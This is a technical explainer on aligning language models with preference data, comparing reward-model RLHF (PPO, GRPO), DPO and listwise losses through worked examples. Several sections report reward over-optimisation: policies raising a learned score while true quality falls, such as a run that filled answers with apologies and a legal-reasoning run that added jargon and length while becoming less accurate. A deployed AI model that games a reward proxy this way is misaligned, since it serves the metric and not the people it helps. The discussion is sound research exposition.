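# DPO, reward-model RLHF and listwise preference losses for aligning language models

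## Preference data, the policy and the objective the methods share

In preference training, usually a late stage in building a language model, developers adjust the model using judgements of its answers. By then the model has learned to continue text from a very large corpus and, in most cases, to imitate answers that people wrote or chose as good. It has not been trained on which of two passable answers people prefer. Such judgements are often easier to collect than expert-written answers, and there are several ways to train on them. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which in its usual form trains a separate reward model first. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) omits the reward model, and a looser group of methods, listwise losses, uses three or more judged answers to the same question at once. RLHF and DPO start from the same objective, and most listwise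 losses use parts of it.

### Prompts, responses and the policy

A prompt is the text that a language model receives, and a response is the text it generates in return (many papers write "completion"). The model produces a response one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole. With x for the prompt, y for the response and t₁, t₂, … for the tokens of y:

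π(y | x) = π(t₁ | x) × π(t₂ | x, t₁) × π(t₃ | x, t₁, t₂) × …

The sequence log-probability is the logarithm of this product, which equals the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. A three-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.09 and a log-probability of about −2.41. Training code uses the sum because the product over several hundred tokens is too small for ordinary computer arithmetic. Every extra token adds a term that is zero or negative, so long responses tend to have low log-probabilities whatever their quality.

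The letter π stands for "policy", a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that picks actions. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, treat the prompt plus the tokens so far as the state, the next token as the action, and the language model as the policy. For preference training, it is enough to think of the policy as the language model being trained, seen as a probability distribution over whole responses.

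Most developers first run supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate chosen responses by raising their log-probability. They then keep a frozen copy of the result as the reference policy, π_ref, and the policy starts out identical to it. When a public preference dataset comes without the SFT model that produced its responses, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), who introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*, make a substitute by fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone.

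### Judgements and the Bradley-Terry model

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early OpenAI experiment, collected preference data by showing labellers a prompt with four continuations and asking them to choose the best. Offering four spread the effort of reading each prompt over more options, and the team asked for a choice because people had trouble giving consistent fine-grained grades. The format that later became standard has only a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. The labels are noisy in either format. On four-way choices, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and with their hired labellers 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries.

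A training method therefore needs some account of how a noisy choice relates to quality. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, from a 1952 statistics paper. It gives each response a score r and makes the chance that one response beats another depend only on the difference of their scores:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Adding the same number to every score for a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons can reveal only relative quality, not absolute quality.

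The model is convenient but somewhat wrong. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in their survey, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, that it rules out cycles, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, although such cycles occur when different qualities decide different comparisons. The model also assumes that everyone shares one set of scores. If annotators fall into groups with different tastes, pairwise choices alone cannot identify the groups, and Raheja and Pochhi report a result that identifying them takes rankings of three or more responses.

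### Reward minus a penalty for straying

Given scores of this kind, the obvious aim is a policy whose responses score highly. RLHF and DPO both start from that aim with a brake attached:

maximise over π:  E[r(x, y)] − beta × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E[r(x, y)] is the average reward of the responses that the policy generates for the training prompts. The rest is the KL penalty. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, which for a single prompt is

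KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) × log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], summed over all responses y.

The KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy is zero when the two agree, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that are unlikely under the reference policy.

A large beta keeps the policy close to the reference, so training changes little, while a small beta lets the policy move far from the reference to gain reward. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, with rewards 1 and 0, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one half. Moving to 90% and 10% raises the average reward from 0.5 to 0.9, a gain of 0.4, at a KL divergence of about 0.37. With beta at 0.1, the penalty is about 0.04, so the move improves the objective. With beta at 2, the penalty is about 0.74, which exceeds the gain, so staying at the reference is better than making the move.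 Lambert adds in *Lecture 6* of his RLHF course that a policy with a small beta can over-optimise, meaning that its training score keeps rising while the quality the score is meant to measure falls.

Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the KL penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model was trained, and it preserves some randomness in the output. In their style tasks it also helped define the task, because labellers judged only style and the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic. Without the penalty, as Raheja and Pochhi note, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, however small its lead. Beta controls the policy's distance from the reference policy only indirectly. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same beta and different random seeds could end at quite different divergences, and in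 some experiments they adjusted beta during training to reach a chosen divergence. Two methods trained at the same beta have therefore not necessarily moved equally far from the reference policy.

### The three families side by side

In reward-model RLHF, developers first fit a reward model to the judgements. They then use a reinforcement-learning algorithm such as PPO or GRPO to raise the reward, minus the penalty, of responses that the policy samples during training. DPO trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. It replaces the reward model's score with an implicit reward, which is beta times the log of the policy's probability for a response divided by the reference policy's. Listwise losses use K judged responses to one prompt together, with K at least three, and many of them keep the implicit reward. Some need a full ranking, which they often model with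 Plackett-Luce, an extension of Bradley-Terry to rankings. Others need a graded score for each response, or only a division into better and worse responses. Developers can therefore use four ranked responses to help fit a reward model, as up to six pairs for DPO, or together in one listwise loss.

### How experiments score the result

The families minimise different losses, so experimenters cannot tell which one trains the better model by comparing losses. They use measures other than the loss, each of which can mislead in a different way.

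The cheapest way to evaluate a policy is to sample responses to fresh prompts and average the scores that a reward model gives them. The main weakness of this score is over-optimisation, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels and optimised policies against the proxies. The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose for a time and then fell. Adding a KL penalty had an effect like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy, though this may depend on their settings. More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons,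 and found that the attainable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. When RLHF is compared with DPO, a score from the reward model used in RLHF training favours RLHF, because the DPO policy was not trained to maximise that score.

A win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one system's response to another's, so two equally good systems score 50%. The judge is now very often a language model. Human and model verdicts agree fairly well. In *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), a model judge and native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese picked the same winner 88 to 93% of the time when neither called a tie. The main weakness of model judges is systematic bias. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) lists biases towards responses in a particular position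 and towards long ones. Judging each pair in both orders largely corrects for position, but length is harder to correct for. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), the longer summary won about 74% of the decided pairs, though it was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. Judges also tend to favour output from their own model family. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for model judges, found this bias in most judges by comparing their verdicts with human labels and with those of unrelated judges.

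Human raters come closest to measuring what the other measures approximate, but they are slow and expensive, and they often disagree. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators reached an agreement of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and most of their disagreements were between a tie and a definite choice. Raters also take shortcuts. Ziegler and colleagues' summarisers learned mostly to copy whole sentences from the source, and labellers preferred the copies even to reference summaries written by people, perhaps because they could judge accuracy quickly by checking for copied text. Ziegler and colleagues also call it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the people whose labels trained it, since a good result may show only that the model has learned their habits.

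AlpacaEval 2 measures a model-judged win rate on a fixed set of 805 instructions, with GPT-4 Turbo as both the opponent and the judge. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed that length could easily change the original score. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be detailed. They fitted a regression to predict the judge's verdict from the model's identity, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero estimates the win rate at equal length, and this narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. The remaining sensitivity to length is the benchmark's main weakness for this report's purposes. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), changing only the length instructions moved one DPO-trained model's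 controlled win rate from 23% to 29%, a difference as large as many that papers report between training methods. The benchmark's instructions are also fairly simple and all in English.

Arena-Hard uses harder questions. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, selected 500 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. A model judge compares each response with a baseline model's, in both orders, on a five-point scale. An optional style control adjusts for length and formatting. Asking Llama 3.1 70B for more detail raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5 without the control, but lowered it slightly, from 41.7 to 39.8, with it. The benchmark's main weakness is that it leans towards technical problems and leaves out multi-turn and non-English conversations, so a higher score may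 be weak evidence of better tone or tact.

Single verdicts on Arena-Hard are also unstable. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, reran the same GPT-4.1 judge on the same responses from version 2.0 of the benchmark. The total score moved by about one point, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of prompts. That is tolerable for ranking two systems but more worrying when a model judge supplies the preference labels for training.

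Both benchmarks closely match Chatbot Arena's human ranking. Length control raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with it from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, though Li and colleagues found the same correlation to be 0.92 over a narrower set of 20 leading models. Trials of training methods usually make a still narrower comparison, between versions of one model that differ only in the loss. A high correlation across a whole leaderboard is weak evidence that a benchmark can distinguish such versions.

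### A running example

Suppose the prompt is "Why do we always see the same side of the Moon?" and a careful judge has graded four responses from 0 to 1. The correct order is A, B, C, D. The last column gives the policy's implicit rewards partway through training. The responses and numbers are invented.

| Response | What it contains | Quality label | Current implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct and clear: the Moon turns once per orbit | 0.9 | 0.2 |
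| B | Correct, but padded | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| C | Vague, half right | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| D | Wrong: the Moon does not turn at all | 0.1 | −0.1 |

An implicit reward of zero means that the policy and the reference policy give a response the same probability, as they do for C. A and B are more likely than under the reference policy, and D is less likely. The size of the change depends on beta. With a beta of 0.1, B's implicit reward of 0.5 means that it is about 148 times as likely as under the reference policy, and A's 0.2 means that it is about 7 times as likely. Because these ratios are relative to the reference policy, they do not by themselves show which response the policy would produce most often.

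The policy orders five of the six response pairs correctly and reverses only A and B. If the implicit rewards are used as Bradley-Terry scores, A's chance of beating B is σ(0.2 − 0.5), or about 43%, when it should be above one half. The quality labels show that A and B are nearly equal and that the big drop comes between B and C, which can't be seen from the order A, B, C, D alone. The policy's one mistake is therefore on the pair where human raters would be most likely to disagree or call a tie.

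## Training a reward model and then optimising against it

Reinforcement learning requires a reward, which most writing tasks lack. In Go, for example, the reward can come from the rules, which determine who has won. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe text generation as a decision problem in which only the reward is missing, since nothing outside the model scores the finished answer. Reward-model RLHF learns a score from judgements and uses it as the reward.

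### The reward model and its loss

Developers usually build the reward model from a language model, often the SFT model. They replace the layer that outputs token probabilities with a small one that turns the model's internal state at the last token into a single number, the score r(x, y).

The loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model. Write y_c for the chosen response and y_r for the rejected one. The probability that the reward model gives to the label actually observed is σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), and training looks for the scores that make the whole set of labels most probable. Maximising a product of probabilities is the same as minimising the sum of their negative logarithms, so the loss for one pair, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it, is

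L = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.31 when the chosen response leads by 1, and 1.31 when it trails by 1. Each training step pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down, in proportion to the probability the reward model assigns to the wrong ordering. A pair the model already orders correctly by a wide margin therefore has little effect.

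### Rankings broken into pairs

Although the loss takes pairs, the labels have often come from longer lists. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt because this collected comparisons faster. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. About 33,000 prompts would therefore give between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, minus ties, which the team dropped.

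At first the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Pairs from one ranking are highly correlated, and each response appears in K − 1 of them, so one pass over the pairs trains the model on each response several times. The team then kept all the pairs from a prompt together as one item in the batch and averaged their losses. With this change, the reward model processes each response once instead of once per pair, which saves much computation, and its accuracy on held-out comparisons improved. A batch held 64 prompts, or up to 2,304 comparisons. Averaging also stops a prompt with nine responses from counting six times as much as a prompt with four.

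For the Moon prompt, suppose a half-trained reward model scores A, B, C and D at 1.0, 1.5, 0.0 and −0.5. Five of the six pairs are in the right order. The average loss is 0.38, and the reversed pair, A and B, contributes over 40% of the total loss. Adding up the pushes from all six pairs gives +1.07 for A, −0.32 for B, −0.07 for C and −0.68 for D. Training therefore lowers B's score, although the judge thought B was nearly as good as A, because the pairs record only that A beat B, not by how much.

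Developers have tried to restore the missing information. Lambert describes a version of the loss that Meta used for Llama 2, which subtracts a margin from the score difference inside σ so that strong preferences require a larger gap than slight ones. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing benefits at larger scale. The early Starling models trained their reward model on whole rankings with a Plackett-Luce loss. Neither change has become standard.

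### PPO: a value model and a clipped update

Once the reward model is ready, developers freeze it and start the reinforcement learning. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores each finished response, and the algorithm subtracts the KL penalty. It then changes the policy's parameters in the direction

advantage × (the direction that makes the generated token more likely)

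The advantage measures how much better a response scored than expected. Without that comparison, training on an easy prompt where every response scores well would make all of those responses more likely, including the worse ones.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) gets its expected reward from a value model. This additional network, typically as large as a language model, predicts the remaining reward at each token. If it predicts 0.5 and the response receives a reward of 0.9, the advantage is 0.4. The value model has to keep learning during training because the expected reward changes as the policy changes. A PPO run therefore involves four models: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value model.

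Generating text is slow, so PPO takes several update steps on each batch. By the later steps the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the responses, and PPO limits the damage by clipping. Let ρ be a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the batch, and let A be its advantage. PPO maximises

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

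where clip holds ρ between the two limits. Take ε = 0.2, a usual value, and a token that had a probability of 0.30. If its advantage is positive, the objective stops rewarding increases once the probability reaches 0.36. If the advantage is negative, it stops rewarding decreases at 0.24. Clipping and the KL penalty do different jobs. Clipping limits the movement within one batch and starts afresh with the next, while the KL penalty counts the whole distance from the reference policy.

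Clipping by ratio is a crude limit when the vocabulary is very large. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares a token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 with one whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. The rare token's ratio is 100, far outside the limits, though its probability rose by only about one percentage point. The common token lost 19 percentage points, but its ratio of 0.81 is just inside the limits. The paper's method instead limits an estimate of how much the distribution changes, and it trained faster and more stably than GRPO on a mathematics test. It is less clear whether the method helps as much with rewards learned from preferences.

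Ouyang and colleagues used an ε of 0.2 and a beta of 0.02, and trained on 256,000 sampled responses to about 31,000 prompts. Their first runs made the policy worse at some standard language benchmarks, so they mixed pretraining text into the updates. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's output to that of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Those win rates measure the effect of the whole pipeline, including supervised fine-tuning, rather than PPO alone.

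### GRPO: the other responses as the baseline

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, does without the value model. The policy generates a group of responses to the same prompt, and the group's average reward serves as the expectation:

advantage of response i = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Every token in a response gets the same advantage. The rest of the method is much like PPO, including the clipping, except that the KL penalty is usually added directly to the loss instead of being subtracted from the reward.

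This example uses the quality labels of the four Moon responses as rewards and assumes that the policy has just generated all four. The rewards have a mean of 0.525 and a standard deviation of 0.334, which gives the advantages in the third column. The last two columns repeat the calculation with B's label cut from 0.8 to 0.4.

| Response | Label | Advantage | Label, B marked down | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
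| A | 0.9 | 1.12 | 0.9 | 1.61 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.4 | −0.08 |
| C | 0.3 | −0.67 | 0.3 | −0.42 |
| D | 0.1 | −1.27 | 0.1 | −1.10 |

With the original labels, GRPO makes A and B more likely and C and D less likely. It pushes A up somewhat more than B, but the advantages don't depend on the policy's existing mistake of giving B a higher implicit reward than A.

Lowering B's score leaves the order A, B, C, D unchanged, but B's advantage goes from clearly positive to slightly negative. A loss that uses only the order would treat both cases the same. GRPO is therefore not a preference loss, even though it uses many responses to one prompt, because it needs a number for each response. The number can come from a reward model, or from an automatic check where answers are plainly right or wrong. Someone with only a ranking could assign 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, which would give B and C advantages of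 0.45 and −0.45, but the gaps between those scores would be made up.

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, labels of 0.90, 0.89, 0.84 and 0.82 would give exactly the same advantages as the original labels, even though the four responses would be almost equally good. If the rewards come from a noisy reward model, GRPO can therefore amplify differences that are mostly noise. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves out the division. However, the division also gives extra weight to hard problems on which only one or two attempts in a large group succeed, and those problems can be the most useful to learn from.

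### Over-optimisation

PPO and GRPO both raise the reward model's score, whatever that score measures. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how this goes wrong. A prompt has three possible responses, which the starting policy produces 49%, 49% and 2% of the time, and their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model measures partly acceptability and partly a spurious feature, and it scores the third response highest. Ordinary samples rarely reveal this error, because the model correctly ranks the first response above the second and the third hardly ever appears. Optimisation still makes the third response more likely. Under the KL-penalised objective, the optimal policy multiplies the odds between two responses by exp(difference in reward / beta). If the third response scored 0.1 higher than the first, a beta of 0.1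 would leave it rare, but a beta of 0.02 would multiply its odds relative to the first by about 148, making it six times as likely.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had come to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy produced more and more apologies until training collapsed.

Gao and colleagues, whose large "gold" reward model stood in for human judges, found a formula for the damage. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b as fitted constants, the gold score under reinforcement learning follows

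R(d) = d × (a − b log d)

The score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and falls back to its starting value at d = exp(a/b), which is about 2.7 times as far out, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. Larger reward models reached higher gold scores, but reward models of any size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger policy gained less from the optimisation but did not over-optimise more, and its score peaked at almost the same divergence. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues later fitted the same formula to DPO and its relatives in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), so leaving out the reward model does not prevent over-optimisation.

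Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget, which sets how far to optimise before stopping, should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By their square-root formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the attainable gain by only about 40%. The pattern held even when noise had reversed a third of the labels. But they tested it by selecting and reweighting responses from a fixed model, and a policy in training may use its KL budget less efficiently. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than picking the best of several samples did.

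Recent training runs show the same rise and fall with other kinds of reward. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. The gold score on medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the training score kept climbing to 72%. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a GRPO run on legal reasoning that got worse almost from the start. Between steps 15 and 45, the training reward rose while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The logged KL divergence was still below 0.01, so a small KL divergence does not rule out this kind of decline. By the end, the answers had more citations, more legal jargon and 86 more words on average. On a larger set of 320 questions, 141 answers had changed from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right.

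Lambert calls over-optimisation "fundamental and unavoidable" in RLHF, because a learned reward can never capture everything that people want. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) qualifies this by pointing out that some reward errors do no harm. For example, a reward model that scored every response exactly one point too high would still rank them correctly. Depending on how the errors relate to the behaviour that optimisation favours, true quality can keep rising, rise and then fall, or fall from the start. The two positions are compatible. Real reward models do have harmful errors, but how soon a policy encounters them varies greatly between set-ups, so developers have to measure it.

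According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining the reward model on new judgements of the policy's latest responses slows over-optimisation, but each round brings a smaller gain than the one before. Ouyang and colleagues did some of this, though most of their comparisons came from the supervised models. Another option is to average several reward models, which helps most where the models make different mistakes.

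### Uses of a separate reward model

A reward model can score any response, including one that no labeller has seen. None of the 31,000 prompts in InstructGPT's reinforcement-learning stage had human labels. The reward model, which had been trained on labellers' rankings, scored all 256,000 responses without further labelling.

A developer can also use the reward model to pick the highest-scoring of several responses, or to choose between saved versions of a model. Ouyang and colleagues selected their SFT models by reward model score because they found that it predicted human preferences better than validation loss did. They used a single 6-billion-parameter reward model to train policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Other methods can replace PPO. In *DDO-RM*, Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) use the reward model's scores to set a target probability for each candidate response, then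 train the policy to match those targets.

A separate reward model can also be tested before it is used for training, by counting how many held-out comparisons it orders correctly. This accuracy is useful, but it does not reliably predict how good a policy the reward model will train. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied reward models that give their verdicts as text, called judges here, and used them to train story-writing policies with online DPO, which samples fresh responses from the policy during training. Judges that wrote out their reasoning first were more accurate on fixed pairs than judges that gave only a verdict, but the verdict-only judges trained the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons, as rated by a larger gold model. Among successive versions of one reasoning judge, the version with 79.2% accuracy trained a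 better policy than the version with 82.3%. The judge's size was a better guide than its accuracy, and a 4-billion-parameter policy did best with a 14-billion-parameter verdict-only judge, the largest tested.

These results call for caution. The gold model was itself a verdict-only judge from the same model family, and when a different model compared 80 pairs of stories, the verdict-only side won only 42. In one run, 94% of the stories from the best verdict-only policy began with the same line, which human readers would presumably have marked down. Even so, a developer choosing between two reward models would probably learn more from doing a short training run with each, and having an unrelated judge or people score the outputs, than from a difference of a few points in accuracy.

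## Direct preference optimisation on pairs

With DPO, developers don't have to choose a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues observed that under the KL-penalised objective each reward has one best policy, and that a short formula connects the two. This let them rewrite the reward model's training loss as a loss on the policy. Their paper came out in May 2023. Lambert recalls that many groups were then struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open, and that most openly available "aligned" models had gone through SFT alone. Researchers took until the autumn to find data and settings that suited DPO, when models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 prompted a great deal of open research.

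### From the shared objective to a loss on pairs

For one prompt x and any reward r, the objective is a sum over all possible responses:

Σ π(y | x) × [r(x, y) − beta × log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]

Maximising this sum is the same as minimising its negative, and dividing by beta does not change where the minimum lies. Because r/beta is the logarithm of exp(r/beta), the reward can move inside the other logarithm. The problem becomes

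minimise over π:  Σ π(y | x) × log[π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / beta))]

This would be a KL divergence if the denominators summed to 1 over all responses, which they generally don't. Their sum is the partition function,

Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / beta)

and dividing each of them by it gives a proper probability distribution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / beta) / Z(x)

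The quantity to minimise then equals KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π* is the optimal policy. To get π* from the reference policy, we multiply each response's probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1.

The earlier prompt has two equally likely responses, with rewards of 1 and 0. The best policy gives the better response a probability of 62% when beta is 2 and 99.995% when beta is 0.1.

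For real prompts nobody can compute π* this way, because Z(x) sums over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ responses of just ten tokens. DPO gets around the sum by solving the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = beta × log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + beta × log Z(x)

The first term is the implicit reward, and the second is the same for every response to the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term with Z(x) cancels. Putting the policy in training in place of π*, and taking the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed label, gives the DPO loss for a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r:

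L = −log σ(r̂(x, y_c) − r̂(x, y_r)),  where r̂(x, y) = beta × log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

This is the reward model's loss with the implicit reward in place of the score. Computing it takes four sequence log-probabilities, one for each response under each of the two models, and the policy generates no text during training.

Writing the reward this way does not restrict which preferences it can represent. Rewards that differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues proved that every such family of rewards contains exactly one that has the form of an implicit reward, provided the reference policy gives every response nonzero probability. Whether DPO in practice reaches the same policy as reward-model RLHF depends on further conditions, including which responses the data cover.

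### The gradient and its weight

Training changes the policy's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, which is

beta × σ(r̂(x, y_r) − r̂(x, y_c)) × [∇ log π(y_c | x) − ∇ log π(y_r | x)]

Here ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in which a response's log-probability rises fastest, so the bracket pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down. The factor with σ is a weight. As in reward-model training, it is the probability given to the wrong order: one half for every pair at the start, when the policy and the reference policy are identical, and less as the chosen response builds up a lead. (The appendix of the DPO paper prints the two rewards in the weight the wrong way round. The main text has them right.)

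Besides reducing the influence of easy pairs, the weight helps prevent the model from degenerating. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a loss without it, which simply raised the log-probability of chosen responses and lowered that of rejected ones. On a task of summarising Reddit posts, the resulting model wrote the word "when" over and over. A log-probability has no lower limit, so an unweighted loss can always improve by making the rejected response less likely. DPO's weight shrinks the gain from doing so as the rejected response becomes less likely, though never to zero.

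Beta determines how far the policy moves before the weight becomes small. A lead of 2 in implicit reward brings the weight down to 12%. With a beta of 0.5, which the DPO paper used for summarisation, the odds between the two responses must shift by a factor of about 55 to produce that lead. With the paper's default of 0.1, they must shift by a factor of about 485 million. Over a few hundred tokens, even the larger shift takes only a small change in probability at each token.

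### Two pairs from the Moon example

The policy's current implicit rewards for the four Moon responses are 0.2 for A, 0.5 for B, 0.0 for C and −0.1 for D. On the pair A over D, the chosen response leads by 0.3, so the loss is −log σ(0.3), or 0.554, and the weight is 0.43. On the pair A over B, the chosen response trails by 0.3, so the loss is 0.854 and the weight is 0.57. Both pairs started at a loss of 0.693, so training has improved the first and made the second worse. The weight on the second pair is only about a third larger than on the first.

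A developer who keeps only the best and the worst response trains on A over D. This pair has the least doubtful label of the six, since hardly any careful judge would prefer the wrong answer to the clear one. But dropping B and C also removes A over B, the only pair that the policy has in the wrong order. Training on A over D might eventually lift A above B, but the loss does not include B. The training pair would also be the same if the judge had ranked B and C the other way round.

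DPO does not require discarding any of the pairs. In a test on film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four completions for each of 25,000 review openings and used all six possible pairs from each set. Using every pair preserves the full ranking of the completions, but not how much better one is than another.

### Why a preferred response can become less likely

The loss depends only on the difference between two implicit rewards, so it can fall while both of them fall. Suppose further training takes A from 0.2 to −0.3 and D from −0.1 to −1.1. The difference grows from 0.3 to 0.8, and the loss drops from 0.554 to 0.371, but with a beta of 0.1, A's probability shrinks by a factor of about 148.

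A's probability can fall even though the gradient pushes it up, because the same parameters produce both responses. If g_c and g_r are the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities, a small step on the pair changes the chosen log-probability in proportion to |g_c|² − g_c · g_r. This is negative when the two gradients point in similar directions and g_r is sufficiently larger than g_c. A and D are both short statements about whether the Moon turns and probably share many words, so lowering D's probability can also lower A's.

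Lambert shows a DPO run on Olmo 1B, a small open model, in which the margin between chosen and rejected responses widened while the log-probability of the chosen responses gradually fell. One run is enough to show that this happens in practice, but is little evidence of how often it does harm.

When both responses become less likely, the probability they lose goes to other responses, which no judge has compared. If those are better than the chosen response, the fall is harmless or even useful. Lambert describes work on pairs in which a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen response and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one. The work suggested that the gap in quality matters more than which models wrote the responses, and the Olmo 3 developers used the idea. But if the probability goes to worse responses, the DPO loss will not show it, so a developer has to sample from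 the policy and read or score the results.

### Ranking accuracy and over-optimisation

A related worry is that the trained policy may still produce the rejected response more often than the preferred one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi et al., 2024) measured ranking accuracy, which is how often a policy gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. Most of the open models tested scored below 60% on common preference datasets. On held-out pairs from one of these datasets, AlpacaFarm, two DPO-trained models, Zephyr 7B and Tülu 2 7B, each scored 42%, which is worse than guessing. Llama 2 Chat and Gemma, which were trained with RLHF, scored 40%.

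Length accounts for part of this. Preferred responses are usually longer, which lowers their probability. Dividing each log-probability by the response's length raised all four models to 53 or 54%. But Chen and colleagues calculate that, without this correction, optimising the objective perfectly on the true proportions of raters preferring each response would typically bring these models to between 93 and 99%.

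The rest of the explanation is that the reference policy can give the rejected response a much higher probability than the chosen one. A modest difference in length can easily cause a log-probability gap of 20. With a beta of 0.1, the chosen response then needs a lead of 2 in implicit reward before it becomes the more probable of the two, so the loss on that pair has to fall from 0.693 to 0.127. If the gap is 50, the loss has to fall below 0.007. DPO can therefore reduce its average loss a long way without reversing many of the reference policy's rankings.

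Chen and colleagues used DPO to train models of up to 7 billion parameters on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. In a run with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the model initially ranked in the wrong order had switched to the right order by the point of lowest validation loss. Most of the improvement came from widening the margin on pairs that the model already ranked correctly.

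These results come from models of 2023 and early 2024, and they don't show that DPO failed at its own task. The loss trains the order of implicit rewards, and a policy can get that order right while its raw probabilities still reflect the reference policy. This is partly the intended effect of the KL penalty. Chen and colleagues also don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. But users receive samples from the policy itself, not from its ratio to the reference policy, so the choice of reference policy strongly affects what DPO produces.

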